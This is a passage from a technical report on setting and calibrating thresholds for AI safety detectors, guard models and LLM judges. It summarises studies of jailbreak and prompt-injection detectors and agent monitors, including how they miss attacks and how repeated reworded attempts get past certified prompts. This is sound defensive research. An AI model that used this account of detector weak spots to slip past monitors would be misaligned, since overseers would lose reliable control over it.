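F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.33, where the detector flags 30% of clean prompts. But this result depends on the test having equal numbers of clean and dirty prompts. If the developer collected 100 clean prompts with the same spread of scores, F1 would be highest at 0.83, where the detector catches only four of the ten dirty prompts.

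Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved two other awkward properties of F1. If the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach, so it is never above 0.5. And if a detector cannot tell dirty items from clean ones, flagging everything maximises its expected F1. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, reports that the F1 of two fine-tuned guards peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. That result is a good reason to question the usual default of 0.5, but it doesn't justify using 0.1 in a product, where harmful prompts are probably much rarer than in the benchmark.

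The cost formula takes the real base rate into account, but its result depends heavily on λ, which is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. In the example, the best threshold is 0.83 when λ is 20, 0.41 when it is 50, and 0.33 when it is 200. Developers rarely know λ precisely, and they often don't know the base rate either. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which combines the two quantities into one ratio. In Hu's formula, this ratio is (1 − π) / (πλ), where π is the base rate. A ratio of 10 makes sense if one request in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one in 10,000 is an attack, the same ratio implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad.

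It also helps to calculate the expected loss from having no detector. Hu found that the language model OLMo-2-7B, used as a moderator, had the lowest expected loss of those compared when harmful content was rare. It flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. If 1% of items are harmful and both kinds of error are weighted equally, it would make about 102 errors per 1,000 items, while flagging nothing would result in 10.

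If scores are true probabilities, the cost rule also gives a threshold directly. For an item that is harmful with probability p, the expected cost is 1 − p for flagging and pλ for not flagging. The detector should flag the item if p is greater than 1 / (1 + λ), or about 2% when λ is 50. Scores are seldom true probabilities, so this threshold often works less well in practice. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) reports that a threshold found by searching a validation set had a lower cost than the theoretical one. When a false alarm was weighted more than 30 times as heavily as a miss, the best threshold was 1, which made the detector useless.

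A developer can state and check a limit on false alarms without estimating π or λ, but should still look at nearby thresholds before settling on one. In the example, allowing two false alarms instead of one would raise the number of hacking requests caught from one to four.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The ROC curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it, AUROC, is the detector's average sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. A developer who allows a false-positive rate of at most 1% will use only the first hundredth of that range. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a security system that can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most one in 10,000, for which 99.99% of the area is irrelevant.

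In the small example, the detector catches all the fraud at the chosen threshold but only a fifth of the hacking. Most people would expect a smaller gap from the AUROCs, which are 0.96 for fraud and 0.82 for hacking.

The gap can be much larger. A detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches α, and everything after that, has an AUROC of 1 − α. So a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 can catch nothing at 5%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a less extreme example, in which two curves have equal areas but one reaches a sensitivity of 80% at false-positive rates below 10% while the other reaches only 50%.

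A probe with a high AUROC can still miss every unsafe case at the chosen threshold, as happened in Gao's tests of agent monitors. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 at predicting whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 unsafe cases, so its true sensitivity was probably below about 8%. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the AUROC treats each attempt separately and the threshold uses the highest score per task.

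For this reason, researchers in neighbouring fields had already changed what they report. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks meant to reveal whether a model's training data included a particular example. It recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and finds that most earlier attacks did poorly by that measure.

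### Thresholds tested on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues applied the quantile procedure to five detectors of jailbreak prompts, four of which use a model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt. HiddenDetect detects activations related to refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth detector, a baseline, uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. They tested all five on four small chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of attack. The attacks included adding an optimised string of characters to the request, translating it into a language with little training data, splitting it into parts, and rewording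 it persuasively.

They first used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate for Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, MTK's rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On real prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%.

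Chance does not explain these results, even with a sample of only 200. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that sampling error alone should rarely push the measured rate above about 9%, and most combinations were above that. When they set MTK's threshold using ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly set, it gave fewer false alarms on real users' prompts, so the difference came from the kind of prompt. MTK and the linear probe gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real ones, partly because both detectors had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. These low scores produced a low threshold, which many ordinary requests exceeded.

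The researchers then set the thresholds on about 1,000 prompts from real users. This brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector also caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average sensitivity over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier figure was so high because the detector was flagging almost a quarter of harmless requests.

The average also hid large differences between families. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family that adds a string of characters to the request, but its sensitivity was only 0.114 at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Sensitivity reached 1.000 at a false-positive rate of 7.6%, because almost all of these attacks scored in a narrow band just below the original threshold. This is close to the worst case for that AUROC, at which a detector could catch nothing up to a false-positive rate of 5.8%. On Llama-3,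 the AUROC for the same family was 0.918 and the sensitivity was 0.002.

With a limit of 1%, no internal detector had an average sensitivity above 0.416 on any of the models. The results for Llama-2, averaged over the twelve families, were:

| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity at 5% limit | Sensitivity at 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.705 | 0.363 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.697 | 0.220 |
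| MTK | 0.935 | 0.570 | 0.125 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.488 | 0.079 |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 0.252 | 0.171 |

Perplexity has an AUROC only slightly better than guessing, yet at the 1% limit it caught more attacks than MTK. It detects strange strings of characters very well but fluent attacks poorly, so it catches almost all attacks from a few families and misses most of the others. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked MTK, the less sensitive detector at that limit, although the better choice would depend on which attacks the system faced.

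Changing the reference prompts had large effects too. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful references with prompts resembling the attack it had missed. On Llama-3, MTK's sensitivity to that family rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while its average for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change reduced sensitivity to the targeted family and cut the average for the others from 0.472 to 0.095. The researchers reset the threshold after each change, so these differences came from changes in the scores. A developer who adds examples of a missed attack therefore has to repeat the whole test, including for attacks the old version caught.

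The attackers did not adapt to the detectors, which probably makes the study's results optimistic. The averages give families with as few as 19 prompts the same weight as families with 500. Sensitivity here means the share of attack prompts caught, whether or not the attack would have worked. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had marked harmful, only three contained harm that someone could act on.

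### Choosing the clean set and its size

The clean set should resemble the traffic on which the developer wants to limit false alarms, so the natural choice is a random sample of real requests with the harmful ones removed. With a prompt that Fomin tested, an LLM judge caught 93% of one kind of attack but flagged 40.6% of harmless items in a general collection of instructions and 91.1% of harmless emails. A single false-positive rate for that judge would mean little unless the clean set were named.

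Hard clean cases tend to score high, so adding many of them to the clean set raises the threshold and the detector catches less harm. It is usually better to set the threshold on ordinary traffic and measure the hard cases separately, so that developers can decide whether the false positive rate on them is acceptable. At the same threshold, the selected probe of Kramár and colleagues flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

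The threshold changes with each new sample of clean examples, even when the clean set is perfectly chosen. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m independent clean scores, and no scores are tied, its true false-positive rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, as Gao explains. The table shows the range that contains the true rate for 95% of samples.

| Clean items | Intended false-positive rate | Range of true rates |
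|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.5% to 45% |
| 200 | 5% | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 200 clean items and a limit of 1%, only two items lie above the threshold, so one unusual prompt can move the threshold a long way. This makes sensitivity uncertain too. MTK caught one attack family 11% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and every time at 7.6%, a difference of 11 prompts in Tehabsim and colleagues' test set of 500 harmless prompts. Both false-positive rates fall within the range for 200 clean items and a limit of 5%. Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure with different samples of 200 from the same users, and one could report that the detector misses most of these attacks while the other reports that it catches them all.

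An interval for sensitivity that treats the threshold as fixed leaves out the error from setting the threshold on a limited sample. A developer can include this error by repeatedly resampling the clean and dirty sets, resetting the threshold and recording the sensitivity each time. The spread of the results will show whether a family's scores are bunched near the threshold.

The quantile procedure also leaves no margin below the false-positive limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, used it to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on each of 1,000 simulated datasets. The true rate was above 5% about half the time. To stay within the limit, a developer has to set a higher threshold, so that fewer clean items score above it, and accept that the detector will miss more harm.

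## Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm or miss rate

How much higher the threshold has to be depends on what the developer wants to guarantee. The simplest answer comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It ranks each new item's score among the scores of the clean set. With n clean items, the conformal p-value of a new item x is

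p(x) = (1 + number of clean items that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means few clean items look as suspicious as x. The detector flags items with a p-value of at most α, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below α.

In the earlier example with ten clean prompts, only one (0.83) scores higher than a new prompt that scores 0.70. The new prompt's p-value is therefore 2/11, or 18%. A prompt that scores 0.90 has a p-value of 1/11, or 9%. With a limit of 10%, the detector flags only prompts that score above 0.83, whereas the plain quantile procedure set the threshold at 0.58.

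### Why ranking works

Suppose the new item is clean and exchangeable with the clean set, meaning that swapping it with any item in the set would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores, and its p-value is its rank from the top divided by n + 1. The p-value is at most α only when the item ranks in the top α(n + 1) places, which happens with probability at most α. Ties can only make a false alarm less likely, because the formula counts every clean item tied with the new one as scoring higher.

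This argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. But the developer must freeze the detector before scoring the clean set, because a detector tuned on those items would score them differently from new ones.

With 2,000 clean items and a limit of 1%, the detector flags an item only if (1 + k) / 2,001 is at most 0.01, where k is the number of clean items that score at least as high. So k can be at most 19, while the plain quantile procedure allows 20. This difference has little effect with 2,000 clean items, but it matters when there are only ten. With ten, a new clean prompt exceeds the plain threshold of 0.58 whenever it ranks first or second out of 11, so the plain procedure's average false-positive rate is 18% instead of the intended 10%.

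With n clean items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 98 items, that is 1/99, slightly over 1%, so a detector with a 1% limit could never flag anything. A 1% limit requires at least 99 clean items, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

The guarantee usually holds even if some harmful items are left in the clean set. These items tend to score high, which raises the p-values of other items. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that this makes the method too cautious about flagging, so the detector raises fewer false alarms than the limit allows and misses more harm, as in Shire and Kim's experiment with ten planted prompts.

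### Limiting misses as well

A developer can limit misses by ranking new items among the dirty set instead. With m dirty items, the formula is

q(x) = (1 + number of dirty items that score no higher than x) / (m + 1).

The detector lets x through only if q(x) is at most β, the allowed miss rate. With 500 dirty items and β set to 5%, it lets an item through only if at most 24 dirty items score as low as that item or lower. A new harmful item then has at most a 5% chance of getting through, provided it comes from the same mix of harms as the dirty set.

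Limiting both false alarms and misses usually creates an undecided zone of items that score too high to let through but too low to flag, which can go to human reviewers. In the small example, with both limits at 10%, the detector flags prompts above 0.83 and lets through prompts below 0.37. That leaves three of the ten clean prompts and six of the ten dirty ones undecided. If 1% of real prompts were harmful, reviewers would read about 30% of all traffic. With a better detector, the two cut-offs can cross, and any single threshold between them then satisfies both limits.

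*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the loss per review below which an undecided zone is worthwhile. This limit is the reduction in loss from errors divided by the share of items sent to reviewers. In the small example, when a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best single threshold produced a loss equal to 248 false alarms per 1,000 prompts. Using two cut-offs avoids all automatic errors on the twenty example prompts but sends 303 per 1,000 to reviewers. The undecided zone is therefore worthwhile if the loss from a review is less than about 0.8 times the loss from a false alarm. This figure is optimistic, since reviewers make mistakes and the detector would make some errors on new prompts.

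The undecided zone can be large for real guard models too. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to predict whether a guard model's decisions are correct. For the guard model Qwen3Guard, only about 36% of decisions could stand without review if at most 10% of those unreviewed decisions were allowed to be wrong.

Conformal methods don't necessarily give the best trade-off between errors and reviews. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested them on identity photos, with undecided cases leading to a request to retake the picture. The conformal method wrongly rejected 3.9% of acceptable photos and asked for retakes in 10.4% of cases. A rule with no guarantee, using cut-offs tuned on the calibration data, wrongly rejected 1.5% and asked for retakes in 7.3%.

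### Average guarantees and guarantees for one clean set

The conformal limit holds on average over all the clean sets a developer might have collected. A developer has only one, and the true false-alarm rate it gives may exceed the limit, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 2,000 clean items and a limit of 1%, the beta distribution described earlier implies that about 47% of clean sets would give a true rate above 1%.

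The "umbrella algorithm" of Tong and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee. The developer chooses a small probability δ, such as 5%, and the algorithm sets the threshold so that the true rate exceeds α with probability at most δ.

The ideal threshold is the score that exactly 1% of all clean traffic exceeds. On average, 20 of the 2,000 clean items score above it, but the number varies between samples according to a binomial distribution. If the developer sets the actual threshold at the 13th-highest clean score, it is lower than the ideal one only when 12 or fewer clean items score above the ideal threshold, which happens about 4% of the time. Using the 14th-highest score would raise that probability to more than 5%.

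The table compares the three rules for 2,000 clean items and a limit of 1%, assuming no ties.

| Rule | Clean scores that may reach a flagged item | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 20 | 1.05% | 56% |
| Conformal p-value | 19 | 1.00% | 47% |
| Umbrella algorithm, δ = 5% | 12 | 0.65% | 4% |

The stronger guarantee also requires more data. Even if the developer sets the threshold at the highest of n clean scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the developer therefore needs at least 299 clean items, which matches the rule of three.

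Other researchers have extended the umbrella algorithm. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the algorithm for wrong labels, lowering the threshold when mislabelled items would make it too strict. *HNPclassifier* (2026) is software for sorting items into several ordered grades, such as harmful, potentially harmful and safe. It limits how often a detector grades an item too mildly.

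The umbrella algorithm's guarantee holds for one limit, which the developer must choose in advance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for every limit at once. With 1,000 clean items and 90% confidence, their adjustment turns a p-value of 0.025 into about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer items.

A clean set that is unrepresentative by chance skews every p-value calculated from it, which causes trouble when combining p-values from many items. Fisher's test, a standard way to check whether a whole batch is clean, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the clean set, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20%. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines p-values over successive prompts to detect new kinds of jailbreak. It sets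 its alarm threshold on separate streams of known attacks, so it doesn't rely on independence.

#### Errors that are not all or nothing

Some errors have degrees. A detector that marks unsafe passages in long responses may find three out of four, and its developer may want to limit the average share that it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal method to such losses. The developer chooses the highest threshold for which

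(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Lᵢ is the loss on calibration item i, here the share of its unsafe passages that the detector misses, and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The formula assumes the new item's loss is B. If each loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as the conformal one.

This guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to limit the share of polyp pixels a model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it missed more than 10% in many of them. Other researchers use related methods to remove doubtful factual claims from a model's answers.

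The method requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. The share of marked passages that are harmless doesn't meet this condition, because raising the threshold can remove a correct mark and leave a false one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some such losses, if removing one calibration item barely changes the chosen threshold.

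### When a judge gives only a few different scores

All of these methods can choose only among the cut-offs that the scores allow, and LLM judges often use few distinct scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked for scores from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 67% of possible pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores also cluster near the top of the scale and change with the random seed.

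*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured how coarse scores affect a guaranteed threshold, using 39,935 public emails and three detectors. The detectors were BERT, a small language model trained for the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were prompted without examples to estimate the probability that an email was phishing. BERT produced 1,176 different scores, while Claude produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10.

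The researchers calculated conformal p-values from 2,000 legitimate emails and compared them with a raw threshold chosen on a validation set containing 1,705 other legitimate emails. Both methods had a target false-positive rate of at most 1%. The test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails.

| Detector | Recall, raw threshold | FPR, raw threshold | Recall, conformal | FPR, conformal |
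|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.996 | 0.008 | 0.995 | 0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.938 | 0.040 | 0.875 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.015 | 0.564 | 0.001 |

The conformal threshold kept all three detectors within the false-positive limit. For Claude, it reduced the false-positive rate from four times the limit to just below it, while recall fell by about six points. For GPT-4o, the only cut-off that met the limit was much stricter than necessary, and the detector missed 44% of the unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o's single scores for this purpose.

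Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of turning scores into probabilities, didn't change the results for Claude or GPT-4o. Both keep the scores in the same order, so they can't separate emails that have the same score. Loosening the limit from 1% to 5% didn't change Claude's conformal threshold. Tightening it to 0.5% reduced Claude's recall to 0.729, and at 0.1% Claude caught only 4% of unwanted emails.

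The comparison probably overstates the advantage of conformal calibration. If 4% of legitimate emails exceeded Claude's raw threshold, about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set should have exceeded it too, but a 1% limit allows only 17. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. More likely, the raw method set the threshold at a score that many emails shared and then flagged all of them. A raw threshold that handled ties more carefully might have matched the conformal one, and Bista and colleagues acknowledge that both methods choose from the same cut-offs.

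#### Getting finer scores

Averaging several runs gives the developer more cut-offs to choose from. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, a single run produced 33 different scores and a conformal recall of 0.285. Averaging three runs produced 105 different scores and a recall of 0.732. The false-positive rate was about 0.5% both times. The original run without randomness had a recall of 0.564, at a third of the cost of averaging. A developer who uses averaging must fix the number of runs before calibrating and use the same number afterwards.

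Another option is to break ties at random, which raised GPT-4o's recall to 0.800, with a false-positive rate of 1.1% on the test set. But 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the system could block an email once and let it through the next time. A judge's token probabilities, where available, can also separate tied items. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using the probabilities for all possible scores, because two responses with the same written score can have different probabilities.

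#### Fewer false alarms at a low base rate

About half of the test emails were unwanted, far more than in most inboxes. Bista and colleagues therefore used BERT's scores to simulate an inbox in which 2% of emails were unwanted. The conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a difference of 25 (95% interval 10 to 43). Precision rose from 0.707 to 0.776 and recall hardly changed. However, BERT's raw threshold already kept false alarms within the 1% limit. The improvement came from a slightly stricter threshold, which a developer could have chosen without conformal methods.

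Only 29% of the unwanted emails were phishing and the rest were ordinary spam, so the recall figures can't predict how well a safety detector would catch jailbreaks or requests for dangerous information. The false-positive guarantee still applies to safety detectors, because the ranking argument doesn't depend on what the scores measure. Coarse scores would probably be a problem there too, since they come from asking a language model to write down a number.

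Bista and colleagues also suggest using p-values to choose between several responses to a suspicious item. Their scheme clears emails with p-values above 0.10, blocks those at or below 0.005, and sends the rest to human reviewers. The guarantee limits the share of legitimate emails that receive each response or a stricter one. A developer of a safety detector could use the same scheme to decide which requests to block and which to send to a weaker model.

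### Certifying a judge's prompt

When a judge outputs only "block" or "allow", the developer can change only the prompt. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces two ways to choose a prompt with a guaranteed limit on the missed-attack rate, the share of attacks that the judge allows.

The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from training examples and tests each one on held-out attacks. It uses the exact binomial method to calculate an upper bound on each prompt's true missed-attack rate. With 20 candidates, a bad prompt could easily look safe by luck, so CPS splits the 10% total allowed chance of error equally among them, 0.5% each. From the prompts whose upper bounds are within the limit, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs.

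The bounds are stricter when there are fewer attacks to test on. To be certified at a 10% miss-rate limit on BIPIA, a dataset with 903 held-out attacks hidden in documents, a prompt can miss at most about 67 of them, or 7.4%. On Deepset, which has 149 held-out attacks, it can miss only five, or 3.4%. CPS could not certify any prompt in four of 12 combinations of judge, dataset and limit.

The second method, CRISP, certified a prompt in all 12. It repeatedly rewrites prompts, using training examples that the judge got wrong and limited feedback from the held-out attacks. Using the full results every time might lead the search to prompts that work only on those particular attacks, so CRISP reveals only coarse information about them and stops when it has used up a fixed allowance.

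The certified prompts kept their miss rates within the set limits on separate test data, but prompts with stricter limits blocked more harmless inputs. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge on BIPIA, the original prompt missed 38% of attacks and blocked 7% of harmless inputs. CRISP's prompt for a 30% limit missed 18% and blocked 11%, while its prompt for a 10% limit missed 1% and blocked 22%. Blocking 22% of harmless inputs would be unacceptable in many products, and the guarantee does not limit how many are blocked.

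Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP procedure on 50 random splits of BIPIA, with a 20% limit on the missed-attack rate. It certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit. Their average missed-attack rate was 9%, less than half the limit, so the method may be blocking more harmless inputs than necessary.

### What the guarantees leave out

A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that a detector catches many harmful items. A detector that scored items at random could meet a 1% limit, but it would catch only about 1% of harmful items. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors built using only safe examples. Conformal calibration suits them because it can also limit false alarms using only safe examples. On Llama-3, the better of the paper's two main detectors had an AUROC of 0.937, compared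 with 0.972 for a probe that also learned from unsafe examples. A developer could guarantee the same false-alarm limit for both but would still need harmful examples to measure what share of them each one catches.

The limit applies to clean traffic as a whole, so the false-positive rate for one language can exceed it. If a detector flags 0.5% of harmless requests in English, which make up 90% of clean traffic, and 5.5% of those in other languages, its overall false-positive rate is 1%. Guaranteeing the limit for each language requires a separate clean set per language, with at least 99 items for a 1% guarantee on average or 299 for the stronger guarantee.

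The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual items. A deterministic detector always gives the same request the same score. If a harmless request scores above the threshold, a user who repeats it will be blocked every time, even if the guaranteed false-alarm rate is 1%. A nurse whose ordinary questions about overdoses score high may face far more false alarms than the average user.

Both kinds of limit require new items to resemble the calibration items. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on legitimate emails from another, its false-positive rate was 2.1%, above the 1% limit. Statistical methods can correct for some changes of this kind.

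Limits on misses are less reliable than limits on false alarms, because attackers choose what to send. If each rewording of an attack had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 22 versions would succeed about 90% of the time. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts on 30 attacks, using up to 100 versions of each. At most two of the attacks got past the CRISP prompt certified at 10%, while about 80% got past a prompt from MIPROv2, a standard optimiser, within 40 attempts. The CRISP result is encouraging, but the certificate covers only single attempts drawn from the same mix of attacks as the calibration data.

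## Turning scores into probabilities

Setting a threshold only requires scores that rank items well, but some decisions require scores that work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. For example, a team might want to block a request automatically only if it is at least 90% likely to be harmful, or weigh that likelihood against how bad a miss would be.

### Measuring how far off the scores are

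A reliability diagram shows whether scores behave this way. The developer groups labelled items by score and plots the share of harmful items in each group against the group's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that the diagram doesn't show how many items each group contains, so a large gap may concern very few of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its group:

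ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share harmfulₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of items in group m and n is the total. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 labelled items:

| Score range | Items | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
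| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.8–1 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.048 |

The ECE is 0.088. This detector is overconfident, meaning its scores are too close to 0 and 1. A team that blocked everything in the top group would wrongly block one item in five, although that group's average score is 0.96.

Studies of guard models usually calculate ECE by comparing the confidence in the verdicts with the share that are right. A score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". This method can miss scores that are consistently too high. Suppose 100 items score 0.2 and 10 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.8 and 70 are harmful. The detector is 80% confident in all 200 verdicts and gets 160 of them right, so its ECE is zero, even though every score is 0.1 too high.

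Grouping scores can also hide errors. If 100 items score 0.62 and 78 are harmful, while another 100 score 0.78 and 62 are harmful, a group containing both has an average score of 0.70 and is 70% harmful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that grouping can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. For one image classifier, the usual 15 groups gave an error of about 0.02, but the true error was at least twice that.

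With few labelled items, chance pushes the estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) upward. A perfectly calibrated detector tested on 200 items spread evenly over ten groups would have a measured ECE of about 7% on average. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that groups with equal numbers of items give better estimates than score ranges of equal width.

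A bigger problem with ECE is that it can hide large errors when harm is rare. Suppose a detector screens 10,000 items and gives 9,900 of them accurate scores near zero. The other 100 score 0.95 on average, but only 30 are harmful. Seventy per cent of the high-scoring items are false alarms, yet the ECE is only 0.65%, because the gap of 0.65 between the average score and the harmful fraction applies to just one item in a hundred. Checking the high-scoring items separately would reveal the problem.

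The Brier score avoids grouping altogether. It is the average squared difference between score and label:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the score of item i and yᵢ is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if not. As Kumar and colleagues explain, it combines squared calibration error with a term for how well the scores separate the classes. If every item in the table had its group's average score, the Brier score would be 0.150, of which only 0.010 would come from miscalibration. A useless detector that gave every item 0.4, the base rate, would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.240. Brier scores can also look small because harm is rare. When 1% of items are harmful, giving every item a score of 0.01 achieves a Brier score of 0.0099, so a detector's Brier score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

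### Three ways to rescale

A developer can usually improve calibration without retraining the detector. The common methods need a held-out set of labelled items that resembles the data the detector will screen. The first two methods work on the logit of the score p, z = log(p / (1 − p)).

**Platt scaling** replaces each score with σ(az + b), where z is the score's logit and σ converts a logit back into a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a and b to minimise log loss, the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label), which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Fitting two parameters takes little data, but the method assumes that the correction follows this curve.

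**Temperature scaling** uses σ(z / T), with a single parameter T. A temperature of 2 changes 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.05 to 0.19. Guo and colleagues found it was often the most effective method for classifying images and documents. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that for a detector with two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0, so it cannot shift all the scores in one direction. In the earlier example, 0.2 should become 0.1 and 0.8 should become 0.7. A temperature can only move both scores towards 0.5 or both away from it, but Platt scaling with a = 1.10 and b = −0.67 corrects both.

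**Isotonic regression** doesn't assume a curve. It sorts the items by score and finds the values q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ qₙ that minimise Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)². This flexibility makes it unreliable on small sets. Applied to the ten clean and ten dirty prompts used earlier to set thresholds, it reduces 20 different scores to four:

| Original score | Prompts | Dirty prompts | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.33 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
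| 0.37–0.41 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.45–0.83 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 0.88–0.97 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The new scores of 0 and 1 are based on seven and four prompts respectively, too few to justify certainty. They also apply only to a population in which half the prompts are harmful. The same is true of probabilities fitted by the other two methods on such a set, so all of these probabilities need adjusting where harm is rarer.

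### When rescaling changes a decision

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a > 0, keep the items in the same order, so they don't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can't reverse two items but can create ties, and the AUROC counts a tie between a dirty item and a clean one as half right. On the twenty prompts above, tying prompts that were in the wrong order raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.925. But any threshold on the new scores flags the same items as some threshold on the old ones, so none of the three methods catches more harm at a given false-positive rate, and rescaling doesn't help a developer who sets the threshold from a clean set.

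Calibration matters when the decision rule uses the probability itself. Suppose a miss is 12 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule flags anything more than 1/13, or 7.7%, likely to be harmful. The detector in the first table would pass an item that scored 0.04. But if 10% of items with that score are harmful, passing one has an expected loss of 1.2 false alarms and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.9, so the detector should flag it.

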